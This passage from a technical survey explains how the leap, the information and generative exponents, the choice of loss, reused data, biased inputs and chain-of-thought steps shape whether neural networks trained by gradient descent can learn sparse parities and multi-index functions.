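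The bound for Gaussian inputs is weaker, on the order of n^(L/2). Abbe and colleagues expect the true value to be n^L there too. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) describes a method that smooths the loss surface and needs only about n^(L/2) examples for functions of one hidden direction.

Other algorithms can learn efficiently even when the leap is large. A method by Chen and Meka learns polynomials of Gaussian inputs that depend on a few hidden directions, using roughly n examples and n³ operations whatever the leap. Like Gaussian elimination for parities, it can do this because it does not rely on correlations alone.

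### The information exponent

The leap extends an earlier measure called the information exponent. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied learners that have to find one hidden direction among n dimensions. Let m be the correlation between the learner's current direction and the correct one. A random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√n. Near m = 0, the average loss behaves like

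constant − c · m^p

and p is the information exponent. They prove that online SGD needs about n examples if p = 1, about n log n if p = 2, and about n^(p−1) if p is 3 or more, up to further logarithmic factors.

The search phase is the time before m reaches a noticeable size. The final descent that follows takes at most on the order of n steps. With n = 1,000 and p = 3, the search takes about a million steps and the final descent about a thousand, so the search uses 99.9% of the data.

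For a function of one Gaussian variable, the leap and the information exponent are equal. Both are 3 for z³ − 3z, but adding z lowers them to 1. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with 500 inputs on both functions. The loss stayed on a plateau for z³ − 3z, but training did not get stuck on the function with the added z.

With several hidden variables, the information exponent describes only the first saddle. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) note in *Online Learning and Information Exponents* that training can get stuck only at this saddle when there is one hidden direction, but can get stuck at others when there are several. The 14-bit function, for example, would have an exponent of 1 because its first monomial is a single bit, but its leap is 5. In a separate test on a function with a leap of 3, Arnaboldi and colleagues found that larger batches considerably reduced the number of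 steps.

Gaussian inputs also raise a problem that does not arise with bits, because the leap can depend on the choice of axes. In terms of z₁ and z₂, the function z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has a leap of 1. With the rotated variables u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, it becomes

√2u₁ + ½(u₁² − 1) − ½(u₂² − 1)

Now u₂ appears only in a term of degree 2, so the leap is 2. Rotation does not change the distribution of Gaussian inputs, and the starting weights have no preferred direction, so the difficulty cannot depend on the choice of axes. For functions like this, Abbe and colleagues use the largest leap over all rotations.

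### Removing the simplifying assumptions

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove a lower bound for ordinary SGD that does not assume added noise or the worst-case errors of the CSQ model. For information exponent p, the bound is on the order of n^max(p−1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Their applications use Gaussian inputs and the loss −y·f(x).

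The proof compares the weights to a random walk. While the gradient contains little signal, noise pushes the weights about equally in all directions, so their alignment with the hidden directions stays near 1/√n. The argument requires that rare, very large gradients do not dominate training. Barzilai and Shamir verify this condition for two-layer networks learning one hidden direction, but have to assume it for deeper ones. The condition appears to fail for Abbe and Sandon's network, which stores examples in its weights, and this is why that network can escape the bound.

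One application is to a target that is the product of p smooth, bounded functions, each of which has an average of zero and depends on its own hidden direction. This target is similar to a parity of p bits, and SGD needs on the order of n^(p−1) steps to learn it. The result supports the conjectured length of the first plateau but does not cover the later ones.

Other work extends the analysis beyond very small starting weights. With small weights, the hidden units barely affect each other at first, so one can study them separately. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, analyse a two-layer network with weights of standard size. The target is a sum of r identical functions, each applied to a different hidden direction, where r grows slowly with n. Ignoring logarithms, the loss drops in three stages:

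| Training time | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| 1/r | the average value of the target |
| 1 | the subspace that contains all r directions |
| r | the individual directions |

After the first drop, the total size of the weights is almost fixed, so useful weights can grow only if others shrink. The hidden units therefore compete, unlike in the earlier proofs. The leap explains the wait before the second drop but not the one before the third. By then the network has found the relevant subspace, and the extra time goes into separating the directions within it. The proof slightly modifies the training for a short interval, but in a simulation with 100 inputs, 20 hidden directions and 250 hidden units, ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages.

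Parts of the target that the network has already learned can also affect later stages. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study an infinitely wide network whose layers train together, with the output layer 1/ε times as fast as the hidden layer. They prove that it learns the constant part of the target in a time of order ε log(1/ε) and the linear part in a time of order √ε log(1/ε). They also show that earlier predictions of when the network learns the quadratic part were wrong because they ignored the parts already learned. In that stage, a small fraction of the hidden units grows considerably, while the others adjust in a way that preserves what the network has learned. The signal-and-noise calculation, which treats each plateau as a fresh search, is therefore only an approximation.

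A simpler model can still predict the learning curve fairly well. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) replaces the network with one number aᵢ for each relevant input and one number b for each term. The model's coefficient on x₁x₂ is proportional to b·a₁a₂, so learning x₁ raises a₁ and speeds up the learning of x₁x₂. The model roughly predicts when the loss drops on staircases of up to three terms, for Gaussian inputs with unequal variances. Turnbull and colleagues did not derive it rigorously from the network's equations, and it becomes less accurate when specialisation among the hidden units matters.

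It is difficult to describe completely how even very small networks learn. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a target with a leap of 2 that also contains a part with a leap of 1. According to the paper, nobody had previously given a complete, rigorous description of how two ReLU units learn such a target.

### When the leap is a poor guide

Like the merged-staircase property, the leap is a reliable guide only when few variables are relevant. Finding them then takes most of the time, and combining them adds only a constant factor. Abbe and colleagues give an example where this may fail. Suppose P bits are relevant and the target is

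x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … + P·x_P + (the product of the odd-numbered relevant bits)

The leap is 1, because every bit appears on its own. Each bit's coefficient also gives its number, so after learning the first P terms one can work out which bits belong to the product. A CSQ learner that knows the general form of the rule needs no further queries. A network trained by SGD still has to express the product, a parity of about P/2 bits, which may be very hard when P is large. Abbe and colleagues consider this difficulty likely but do not prove it.

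Combining the variables can take time even when there are only three. Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, using 50 Gaussian inputs. Its weights quickly aligned with the three relevant inputs, but the network had difficulty fitting the monomials. A five-layer ResNet reached a better fit sooner. A two-layer network can easily represent this function, and Abbe and colleagues leave open why depth helps.

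The leap can also be misleading when coefficients shrink as n grows. Barzilai and Shamir consider the sine of a weighted sum of n Gaussian inputs, where the weight vector has length √n. The useful part of the gradient is exponentially small, and they prove that the loss of a two-layer network barely changes for at least e^(n^⅓) steps, even though the information exponent of 1 would suggest fast learning.

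The leap can overestimate the difficulty too. The product of all n bits has a leap of n, but a network whose weights start at +1 or −1 can learn it in one step. The exponent for a given target also depends on the training set-up. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that most sparse functions have a leap of 1 when the bits are biased, and *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that the learning rate can change which exponent applies.

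## How the loss function, repeated data and the input distribution change what is learnable

The leap, as Abbe and colleagues defined it, describes training with the squared loss, a fresh example at every step and unbiased inputs. Changing any of these can lower a function's leap without changing any label. A different loss does not help with sparse parity, but biased inputs can make it easy to learn.

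### What different losses reveal about the label

The gradient for a weight is the average of the loss's derivative with respect to the output times the output's derivative with respect to the weight. The label y affects only the first derivative. For the squared loss, this derivative is 2(f(x) − y), so the gradient depends on the label only through its correlation with some function of the input. Gradient descent can therefore learn no more than a CSQ learner could.

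For the absolute loss, |y − f(x)|, the slope with respect to the output is +1 when the output is above the label and −1 when it is below. The gradient therefore depends on whether the label exceeds a threshold, which is the output itself. By combining several thresholds, a learner can measure correlations with any function of the label, such as y² or y³.

*On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) redefines the leap so that it depends on the loss function. A monomial counts as a possible step if it correlates with any function of the label that the loss gives access to. The paper proves that the number of queries needed at a fixed tolerance grows as n^L, where L is this redefined leap.

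Take the target

y = a·x₁x₂x₃ + b·x₁x₂x₄

Under the squared loss its leap is 3, because either monomial adds three new bits if it comes first. Since every squared bit is 1, the square of the label is

y² = a² + b² + 2ab·x₃x₄

For example, if a = 2 and b = 1, the label is ±3 when x₃ and x₄ are equal and ±1 when they differ. A learner that can use the size of the label finds x₃ and x₄ first, then x₁ and x₂, so the leap falls to 2. With n = 100, this reduces the number of queries from about a million to about 10,000, ignoring constants.

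The absolute loss gives access to this information without squaring the labels. The slope of the loss at an output of 2 minus the slope at an output of −2 is 0 if the label is 3 or −3, and 2 if it is 1 or −1, so the difference equals 1 − x₃x₄. A network that outputs exactly zero on every input would not get this information, because the slope at zero only separates positive labels from negative ones.

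The leap can fall further. Joshi and colleagues consider a label equal to the sum of the four three-bit products of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. The cube of this label contains each bit as a separate term, with a coefficient of 6.

| Target | Leap, squared loss | Leap, absolute loss | Shorter monomials in a power of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ | 3 | 2 | x₃x₄ in y² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | 1 | every single bit in y³ |
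| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 1 | x₂, x₃ and x₄ in y² |
| x₁x₂…xₖ | k | k | none |

They tested a version of the second target with random coefficients between −2 and 2, training a two-layer network on one fresh example per step with n = 100, 300 and 500 input bits. Under the squared loss, the network stayed near its starting point for a number of steps that grew faster than n, but under the absolute loss it learned in a number of steps proportional to n. Adding |y − f(x)|³ to the squared loss had the same effect as using the absolute loss.

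Under their theorem for two-layer networks, order n examples are enough when the leap for the loss is 1. The theorem requires a convex loss that is smooth everywhere, which excludes the absolute loss, so the evidence from networks for that loss comes from simulation. It also assumes that the layers are trained separately, with slightly different learning rates for different inputs to break symmetries.

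The hinge loss gives as much information as the absolute loss. Other losses can fall between the squared and absolute losses, and for some targets a different loss is worse than the squared loss.

The third target is a staircase function, and the choice of loss affects whether learning it in stages is necessary. Under the squared loss, a learner that chooses its queries based on earlier answers needs about n of them, while one that must fix all its queries in advance needs about n⁴. Under the absolute loss, order n queries are enough in both cases, because every hidden bit correlates on its own with either y or y², so a learner can find all the bits at once.

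None of this makes a parity easier to learn. Its label has only two values, so, as with the SQ bound, correlations with the label already contain all the information about the hidden set. Squaring the label, for instance, adds no information because the result is always 1. Joshi and colleagues prove that the leap is the same for SQ and CSQ learners whenever the label has two values, as in every yes-or-no classification task.

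### Using the same examples again

Training on an example twice can also give access to powers of the label, even with a loss that normally reveals only correlations. Suppose the loss is −y·f(x) and the network is a single hidden unit, f(x) = σ(w·x). One step on an example adds η·y·σ′(w·x)·x to the weights. If the next step uses the same example, the sum w·x entering the unit has changed by

η · y · σ′(w·x) · (x·x)

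For bits, x·x = n. With a learning rate of 1/n, the sum has therefore shifted by y·σ′(w·x), which depends on the label. The second update is then proportional to

y · σ′(w·x + y·σ′(w·x)) · x ≈ y·σ′(w·x)·x + y²·σ′(w·x)·σ″(w·x)·x + …

where σ″ is the slope of σ′. The second term contains y², and later terms contain higher powers. For the target 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄, the y² term brings in the correlation with x₃x₄ that the first step could not use.

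For a fresh example x̃, the product x·x̃ is typically about √n in size, with a random sign, so the first step changes the unit's response to x̃ only slightly, and the change is unrelated to x̃'s label. With n = 10,000, the change is about 100 times smaller than for a repeated example.

Joshi and colleagues describe two steps on the same batch as roughly equivalent to one step on a modified loss that is not the squared loss. They credit Dandi and colleagues (2024) with showing that two such steps can go beyond the CSQ limits. They also expect training ordinary networks on repeated data to remain within the SQ limits. If so, repeating data can't make a parity on unbiased inputs easy to learn.

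### The generative exponent

A function's information exponent can overstate how hard it is to learn if the learner can transform the labels. Consider y = z³ − 3z, where z is the component of a Gaussian input along one hidden direction. The information exponent is 3 because y has no correlation with z or z². But y exceeds 2 exactly when z does, so the average input among examples with labels above 2 points along the hidden direction. Cubing the labels also reveals this direction, since the average of y³z is 324 while the average of yz is zero.

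Damian, Pillaud-Vivien, Lee and Bruna (2024) define the generative exponent g as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. For an SQ learner, the number of examples needed is at least about

n^max(1, g/2)

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* that a two-layer network trained with a modified form of gradient training can reach this limit, up to logarithmic factors. The counts below omit constants and logarithms.

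| Target | Information exponent | Online SGD, n = 1,000 | Generative exponent | SQ limit, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 1 billion | 2 | 1,000 |
| z²·e^(−z²) | 4 | 1 billion | 4 | 1 million |

Every polynomial of one hidden direction has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, so on the order of n examples are enough, whatever its degree. The third target is not a polynomial, and transforming its labels does not help. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the number of examples needed for this target grew roughly as n², as the formula predicts. Their method still improves on online SGD because it extracts a stronger signal from the same data.

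According to *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Lee and colleagues (2024) showed that networks can learn targets with a generative exponent of at most 2 from about n examples by reusing data. These targets include all polynomials of one direction. Dandi and colleagues proved a similar result for several hidden directions, but only for targets in the easiest class. For a harder class, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2024) proved only that the weights become partly aligned with the hidden directions after about n·log²n examples.

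### The generative leap

When a target depends on several hidden directions, a learner can use those it has found to look for the others. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) treats the directions already found as part of the label. Each stage then uses the lowest-degree polynomial in the remaining directions that correlates with some function of this extended label. The generative leap is the highest degree needed at any stage when the directions are found in the order that keeps this number lowest. It is never larger than the ordinary leap for Gaussian inputs.

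Damian and colleagues prove that order n^max(1, g/2) examples, where g is the generative leap, are enough for an algorithm that does not know the form of the target. They also prove a matching lower bound within the low-degree polynomial framework, a standard way of estimating what efficient algorithms can do. For polynomials and many ReLU networks, g is at most 2, so about n examples are enough. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) explains that Chen and Meka's method works for the same reason, since it transforms the labels so that the leap of a polynomial falls to at most 2.

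The Gaussian version of a parity, y = sign(z₁z₂…zₖ), stays hard. Flipping the sign of any one variable flips the label, so a polynomial can correlate with the label only if it contains all k variables. Its degree must therefore be at least k. Transforming the label doesn't help, because it has only two values. The generative leap is therefore k, and with n = 100 and k = 10 the formula gives n⁵, or 10 billion examples.

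Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of polynomial targets from about n examples in about n² time. Training has to stop changing the hidden layer at the right moment. Stopping too early leaves noise from the limited data, while continuing too long turns all the hidden units toward the most prominent direction, and the network loses the others. The main requirement is that every hidden direction be detectable from the start, which excludes targets with directions that become detectable only after the network has found earlier ones. It is an open question whether networks can learn those targets as efficiently.

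Learning those targets in stages can take fewer examples. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, give the example z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, where each z is the sign of a Gaussian input along a hidden direction. A method that looks for all three directions at once needs about n^1.5 examples, while one that finds z₁ first needs about n. With n = 10,000, that is about a million examples compared with 10,000.

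They also show that the leap can depend on whether one counts examples or computing time. For some targets and input distributions, the sequence of steps that uses the fewest examples is not the one that takes the least computing time, and their lower bounds suggest that no algorithm can minimize both.

### Why biased inputs reveal the hidden set

Changing the inputs makes a parity easier to learn, but changing the loss or repeating the data does not. One such change to the inputs keeps the bits independent but gives each an average of m instead of zero. With m = 0.9, each bit is +1 in 95% of samples.

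As in the calculation of the first gradient, y·xᵢ is a product of k − 1 bits if position i is in the hidden set, and of k + 1 bits if it is not. On a hidden position its average is therefore m^(k−1). The averages of y and xᵢ are m^k and m. The covariance, which is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, is

m^(k−1) − m^k · m = m^(k−1)(1 − m²)

At any other position, the average of y·xᵢ is m^(k+1), so the covariance of xᵢ with the label is m^(k+1) − m^k · m = 0. When m is not 0, 1 or −1, the hidden positions are therefore exactly those with nonzero covariance with the label.

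| k | m | Covariance on hidden positions | Examples at which signal equals noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 350,000 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.074 | 31 |

The last column gives the number of examples at which the covariance on a hidden position equals the typical error in measuring it on an irrelevant one. Reliably identifying the whole set among 100 positions takes a few dozen times as many, which is still only about a thousand examples for k = 10 and m = 0.9. On unbiased inputs, a learner that works from averages has to choose among 17 trillion possible sets.

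The covariance depends strongly on the size of the bias. At m = 0.5, each additional hidden bit halves the covariance. The covariance is greatest when m² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives m = 0.905 for k = 10. If the bias is adjusted to k in this way, the covariance falls only in proportion to 1/k. With k = 10 and a bias of only m = 0.1, the signal would equal the noise only after about 10¹⁸ examples, so trying every set would be faster.

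Biased inputs also give a learner partial credit. Write each bit as m + cᵢ, where cᵢ has an average of zero. A three-bit parity then becomes

x₁x₂x₃ = m³ + m²(c₁ + c₂ + c₃) + m(c₁c₂ + c₁c₃ + c₂c₃) + c₁c₂c₃

This contains every shorter product, including each bit alone, so its leap is 1. For a ten-bit parity with m = 0.9, the squared loss of 1 splits up as follows.

| Part of the target | Share of the loss, unbiased inputs | Share of the loss, m = 0.9 |
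|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 12% |
| Single bits | 0% | 29% |
| Pairs | 0% | 30% |
| Triples | 0% | 19% |
| Longer products | 100% | 10% |

The same rule has many intermediate stages on biased inputs but none on unbiased ones, so whether a network can learn a compact rule gradually depends on the data as well as the rule.

### Training on one distribution and testing on another

Someone who wants a network to compute parities of unbiased bits could train it on biased ones. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "positive distribution shift" for cases where learning is easier when the training inputs come from a different distribution than the test inputs, with the same labelling rule for both.

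Biased data alone may not be enough. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on a parity of 25 bits out of 50. After a million steps, they compared three types of training data:

| Training inputs | Success on unbiased test inputs |
|---|---|
| Unbiased | no |
| Biased, m = 0.96 | no |
| Half biased, half unbiased | yes |

With m = 0.96, each bit is −1 only 2% of the time. About 91% of the biased inputs therefore have at most one −1 among the 25 hidden positions, so a network can do well on them without learning to handle more than one. Unbiased inputs have 12.5 on average. The biased half of the mixed data shows which positions matter, and the unbiased half provides examples of the full rule. Training on the mixture also worked when 2% or 5% of the labels were wrong.

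Medvedev and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm can learn a parity of any size from such a mixture with on the order of n² log n examples, even when some labels are wrong. In the biased half, each bit is −1 with probability 1/n. With n = 100, about 37% of these strings contain exactly one −1, and the label then shows whether that bit's position is in the hidden set. Their bound for a simplified form of SGD, whose starting weights depend on k, is much larger, on the order of n⁹ examples up to logarithms.

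The biased distribution does not depend on the hidden set, so one can prepare it without knowing that set. Medvedev and colleagues describe an earlier result by Daniely and Malach (2020) that used a distribution that does depend on it. In half of the training inputs for that result, the hidden bits all had the same value. Any two hidden bits are then correlated, while other pairs are not, so the inputs reveal the hidden set even without labels. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) also notes that these distributions leak information about the relevant bits.

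Other researchers have changed the order of the data as well. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) trained networks first on randomly biased inputs and then on unbiased ones, and showed that this curriculum makes parities learnable. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) proved an advantage for curricula on parities with mixed inputs. Medvedev and colleagues argue that the overall mix matters more than the order, and their 25-bit experiment used one fixed mixture throughout. (In Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), *Learning through Internalization*, training on intermediate results is a related kind of shift, which also changes what the network has to predict.)

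The benefit extends beyond parities. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* gives each input bit its own random bias. With high probability, every relevant bit then has a sizeable correlation with the label, and a two-layer network can learn any function of a few bits from about n² examples. Shifting the mean of Gaussian inputs has a similar effect. If the mean of z moves from 0 to μ, the target z³ − 3z gains a linear term with coefficient 3μ², and its information exponent falls from 3 to 1.

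Medvedev and colleagues tested random biases on a function of nine bits out of 50, a seven-bit parity multiplied by the maximum of two other bits. The function has leap 7 on unbiased inputs. A network trained on half randomly biased and half unbiased data learned it far more efficiently than one trained on unbiased inputs alone. For a seven-bit function of the same type, the advantage grew with n.

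A learner can sometimes turn unfavourable inputs into favourable ones. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) points to attacks on learning with errors, a cryptographic problem. The attackers transform ordinary samples into ones that give a more useful gradient. Gaussian elimination does something similar for parities by multiplying examples to obtain strings with a single −1.

### From "parity is hard" to "this skill is hard"

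The lower bounds for sparse parity assume unbiased inputs and a learner that works from averages. They do not show that other short rules are hard, or even that sparse parity is hard on other data. To argue that gradient descent will struggle with a skill because the skill resembles a parity, one would also have to show that the training data lack simpler correlations with the relevant features. Real-world data are rarely as uniform as random bits. Many skills also have more than two possible outputs, so a different loss or repeated examples might help with them even though they don't help with a parity.

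However, irregular data do not guarantee that a skill is easy to learn. The calculations for biased bits assume that the bits are independent, and a small bias helps little with a ten-bit rule. Researchers also chose the biases and the mixture in the experiments deliberately. Nobody has shown that ordinary training data contain the right mixture for a given skill.

A good choice of inputs can't make everything learnable either. If the distribution must be chosen without knowing the target, some small circuits stay hard to learn under standard cryptographic assumptions, even for a learner that can ask for the label of any input. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a specially designed network can learn any function that a small circuit computes if the training distribution may depend on the target, but their proof works by hiding a description of the target in the inputs, which they call a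 form of cheating. It is an open question whether ordinary networks can learn every small circuit from data suited to that circuit.

The choice of test data also affects how sudden learning appears. Suppose a network has found nine of the ten hidden bits of a parity and outputs their product. Its answer is correct whenever the missing bit is +1, which happens 95% of the time on biased inputs with m = 0.9 but only 50% of the time on unbiased ones. The network would therefore appear to have nearly learned the rule if tested on the biased inputs, but to have made no progress if tested on the unbiased ones.

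## Learning parity when intermediate steps are shown

Adding partial results to each training example can also make a sparse parity easier to learn, even when the inputs are unbiased. Suppose that, after the input bits, each example lists the product of the first two hidden bits, then the product of the first three, and so on up to the label. A ten-bit parity then becomes nine small problems, each of which is to multiply two earlier values in the example.

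### How partial products divide the search

Number the hidden bits 1 to k, and let z₂ = x₁x₂, z₃ = z₂x₃ and so on, so that the last partial product is the label. Each one is the product of two numbers that already appear in the example. With n = 100 and k = 10, a learner without these steps has to find one set among about 1.7 × 10¹³. A learner with them has nine searches over about 4,950 pairs each, or 45,000 pairs in total. (The later searches are slightly larger because earlier partial products are also candidates, which brings the total to about 48,000.)

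The steps also give feedback on partial solutions. The parity of the correct pair matches z₂ on every example, while that of a wrong pair matches it half the time, so the learner can confirm that it has found x₁ and x₂ before it knows anything about the other eight bits.

The intermediate steps mainly save computation, and the number of examples needed falls much less. About 26 examples are enough to rule out almost every wrong pair in all nine searches, compared with 54 for the ten-bit set.

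Partial products can also form a tree. With eight hidden bits, one can write four products of two bits, then two products of four bits, and finally the label. A tree and a chain both contain k − 1 products, but in the tree an error passes through at most log₂ k levels.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that intermediate steps let a neural network learn a task that it could not learn without them. Earlier theorems had shown only that learning fails when the steps are missing. The task was a parity of n/2 hidden bits, with the partial products arranged in a tree. The network was recurrent, meaning that it reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. It learns the parity in a number of updates polynomial in n when the steps are shown,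 whereas gradient descent on exact averages needs exponentially many updates without them.

The proof uses teacher forcing, which means that during training the network predicts each step from the correct earlier steps. After training, it predicts each step from its own earlier outputs, so one mistake can make every later step wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates on the individual steps. For example, nine steps with an error rate of 0.1% each give a wrong answer at most 0.9% of the time.

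They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. On the 32-bit task, the transformer learned nothing in more than 2 million updates without the intermediate steps, but it learned easily with them. Accuracy still rose abruptly, from just above chance to over 95%.

The theorem extends to every function computable in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function, and the output of each gate can serve as an intermediate step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these functions include some that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from inputs and final answers alone.

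*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies models that predict a sequence one token (a symbol or piece of text) at a time. When a sequence contains intermediate steps, the model is trained to predict each step and then uses that step as input for the next prediction. Malach proves that even linear predictors, which are very simple models, can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently when they are trained on suitable sequences.

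A linear predictor can't multiply two bits directly, but it can do so with one extra token:

u = sign(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

x₁x₂ = sign(2u − x₁ − x₂ + 1)

The token u is +1 only if both bits are +1. Each line is a threshold on a weighted sum, which is easy to learn. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its "length complexity", and shows that parities need only about log n of them, compared with about n in the construction of Wies and colleagues. The shorter sequences require more complex predictors, which take more data or computation to train.

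*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended the theory to a one-layer transformer that uses a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written out before the final answer. To compute each step, the transformer takes a weighted average of earlier tokens and applies a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If the average covers just two bits, it is 0 when they differ and 1 or −1 when they agree, so φ returns their product. Training therefore only has to find which two tokens to average.

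At the start of training, the transformer gives every earlier token equal weight, so the gradient for a step z contains the average of z·xₐ·x_b for every pair of earlier tokens. This product is always 1 for the correct pair and averages to about zero for almost any other pair. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with teacher forcing and slightly more than n² examples, a single update learns any parity almost perfectly when n is large.

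For comparison, they prove a lower bound for learning without intermediate steps when k grows in proportion to n. With exponentially many examples, a learner needs exponentially many gradients if the gradients contain tiny worst-case errors. The bound is much weaker for datasets of polynomial size. With about n^(11+ε) examples, where ε is a small constant, it is only slightly more than n^(ε/4) gradients, compared with one gradient when the steps are available.

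The gap was much clearer in their experiments. They trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 examples of 64 bits with 32 hidden positions:

| Training method | Loss on the steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | not part of training | no better than guessing |
| Steps, each predicted from the model's own earlier outputs | fell, then became unstable | no better than guessing |
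| Steps with teacher forcing | fell to nearly zero | learned |
| Steps from the model's own outputs, with a consistency filter | fell in stages | learned |

The filter tests the model on extra unlabelled inputs. If the model's outputs at one level of the tree are nearly all −1, the model has not learned that level, and the filter blanks out the steps that depend on it. Kim and Suzuki prove that a version of this method needs only log₂ k updates for k hidden bits, or five updates for 32 bits. This version does not use teacher forcing, but it still compares every step with its correct answer.

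With teacher forcing, learning was gradual in parts. The loss on the steps fell steadily after a short initial delay, but the loss on the final answer stayed flat until the model had learned nearly all the lower levels.

### Globality and the parity of all bits

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) extends this reasoning to tasks other than parities. It defines the globality of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the input, give usable information about the answer. A sparse parity with k no larger than n/2 has globality k. Writing out the cumulative products reduces the globality to 2, because each step depends on two earlier tokens.

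One conjecture is that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as n grows. Unlike the leap, globality applies to inputs of any kind, including text, but it covers only the first improvement over guessing, not the later plateaus.

One of the examples from Abbe and colleagues has no hidden set. The input lists the connections among 2m points, which form either one loop or two loops of m points each, and the task is to tell whether two marked points are connected. Any m − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least m. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed for m of 7 or more, even after 100,000 steps with 512 fresh examples each. When the training data also showed the path from one marked point, the globality fell to 3 and a transformer learned the task easily. Abbe and colleagues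 have proved the negative half of their conjecture only for a variant of this task, under technical assumptions.

A model that learns from written steps may still fail on longer problems. After training on paths of 6 connections, a transformer could not handle paths of 12, even though the number of points was the same. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by making each step depend only on the question and the previous step. With this restriction, a transformer trained on parities of up to 30 bits could solve parities of 50 to 55 bits.

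In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) studied the product of all n bits. Their upper bound on the error grows exponentially with n when the model answers directly, but only in proportion to n when it writes out the steps, because each step multiplies only two numbers. The larger bound does not prove that direct training fails.

Their result also assumes that training finds a solution whose weights are no larger than those of a network they construct by hand, and whose loss is no more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Trained networks met both conditions by a factor of about 100, but the tests covered only functions with products of up to five bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh could not get training to converge on longer products.

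### Removing the steps again

Writing out every step makes a model slow. In 2026, Tsilivis and colleagues studied what they call internalization, in which further training can teach a model to give the same answer in far fewer steps. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can first learn a sparse parity with written steps and then learn to answer directly as the steps are removed one at a time.

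The training data begin with the full chain x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on. In each later phase, the first remaining step disappears, and the model has to produce the next one immediately after reading the input:

| Phase | Required output right after the input | New position to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 1 |
| 2 | x₁x₂ | 2 |
| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 |
| … | … | … |
| k | the whole parity | k |

At the start of phase 3, the model already outputs x₁x₂. Multiplying this output by the new target gives (x₁x₂)(x₁x₂x₃) = x₃, so the missing bit now produces its own signal. Each phase adds one variable, much like a staircase function. With n = 100 and k = 10, this amounts to ten searches over 100 positions.

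Each phase needs on the order of n³ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and about n updates. The total is polynomial in n for any k, unlike the SQ bound for learners that see only final answers. The final model is correct on every input. The theorem makes the task easier by assuming that the transformer already contains a fixed function that distinguishes odd sums from even ones, so it only has to learn which positions to add. The proof rounds the weights to whole numbers after each phase, but experiments succeeded without rounding.

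In a more ordinary setting, Tsilivis and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on a parity of 12 out of 25 bits, with 10% of the labels wrong. They supplied the partial products as extra inputs and gradually replaced them with zeros. The network learned to predict the parity without the extra inputs, while a network that never had them failed. This problem has only 5.2 million possible hidden sets, so a computer could easily try them all.

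They also trained transformers to add a sequence of numbers modulo m, where the total returns to 0 whenever it reaches m. For m = 2, the final total is the parity of all the inputs. With sequences of 15 to 25 numbers, training on the final total alone failed, and training on every running total succeeded. Removing the running totals one at a time often produced a model that could give the final total directly.

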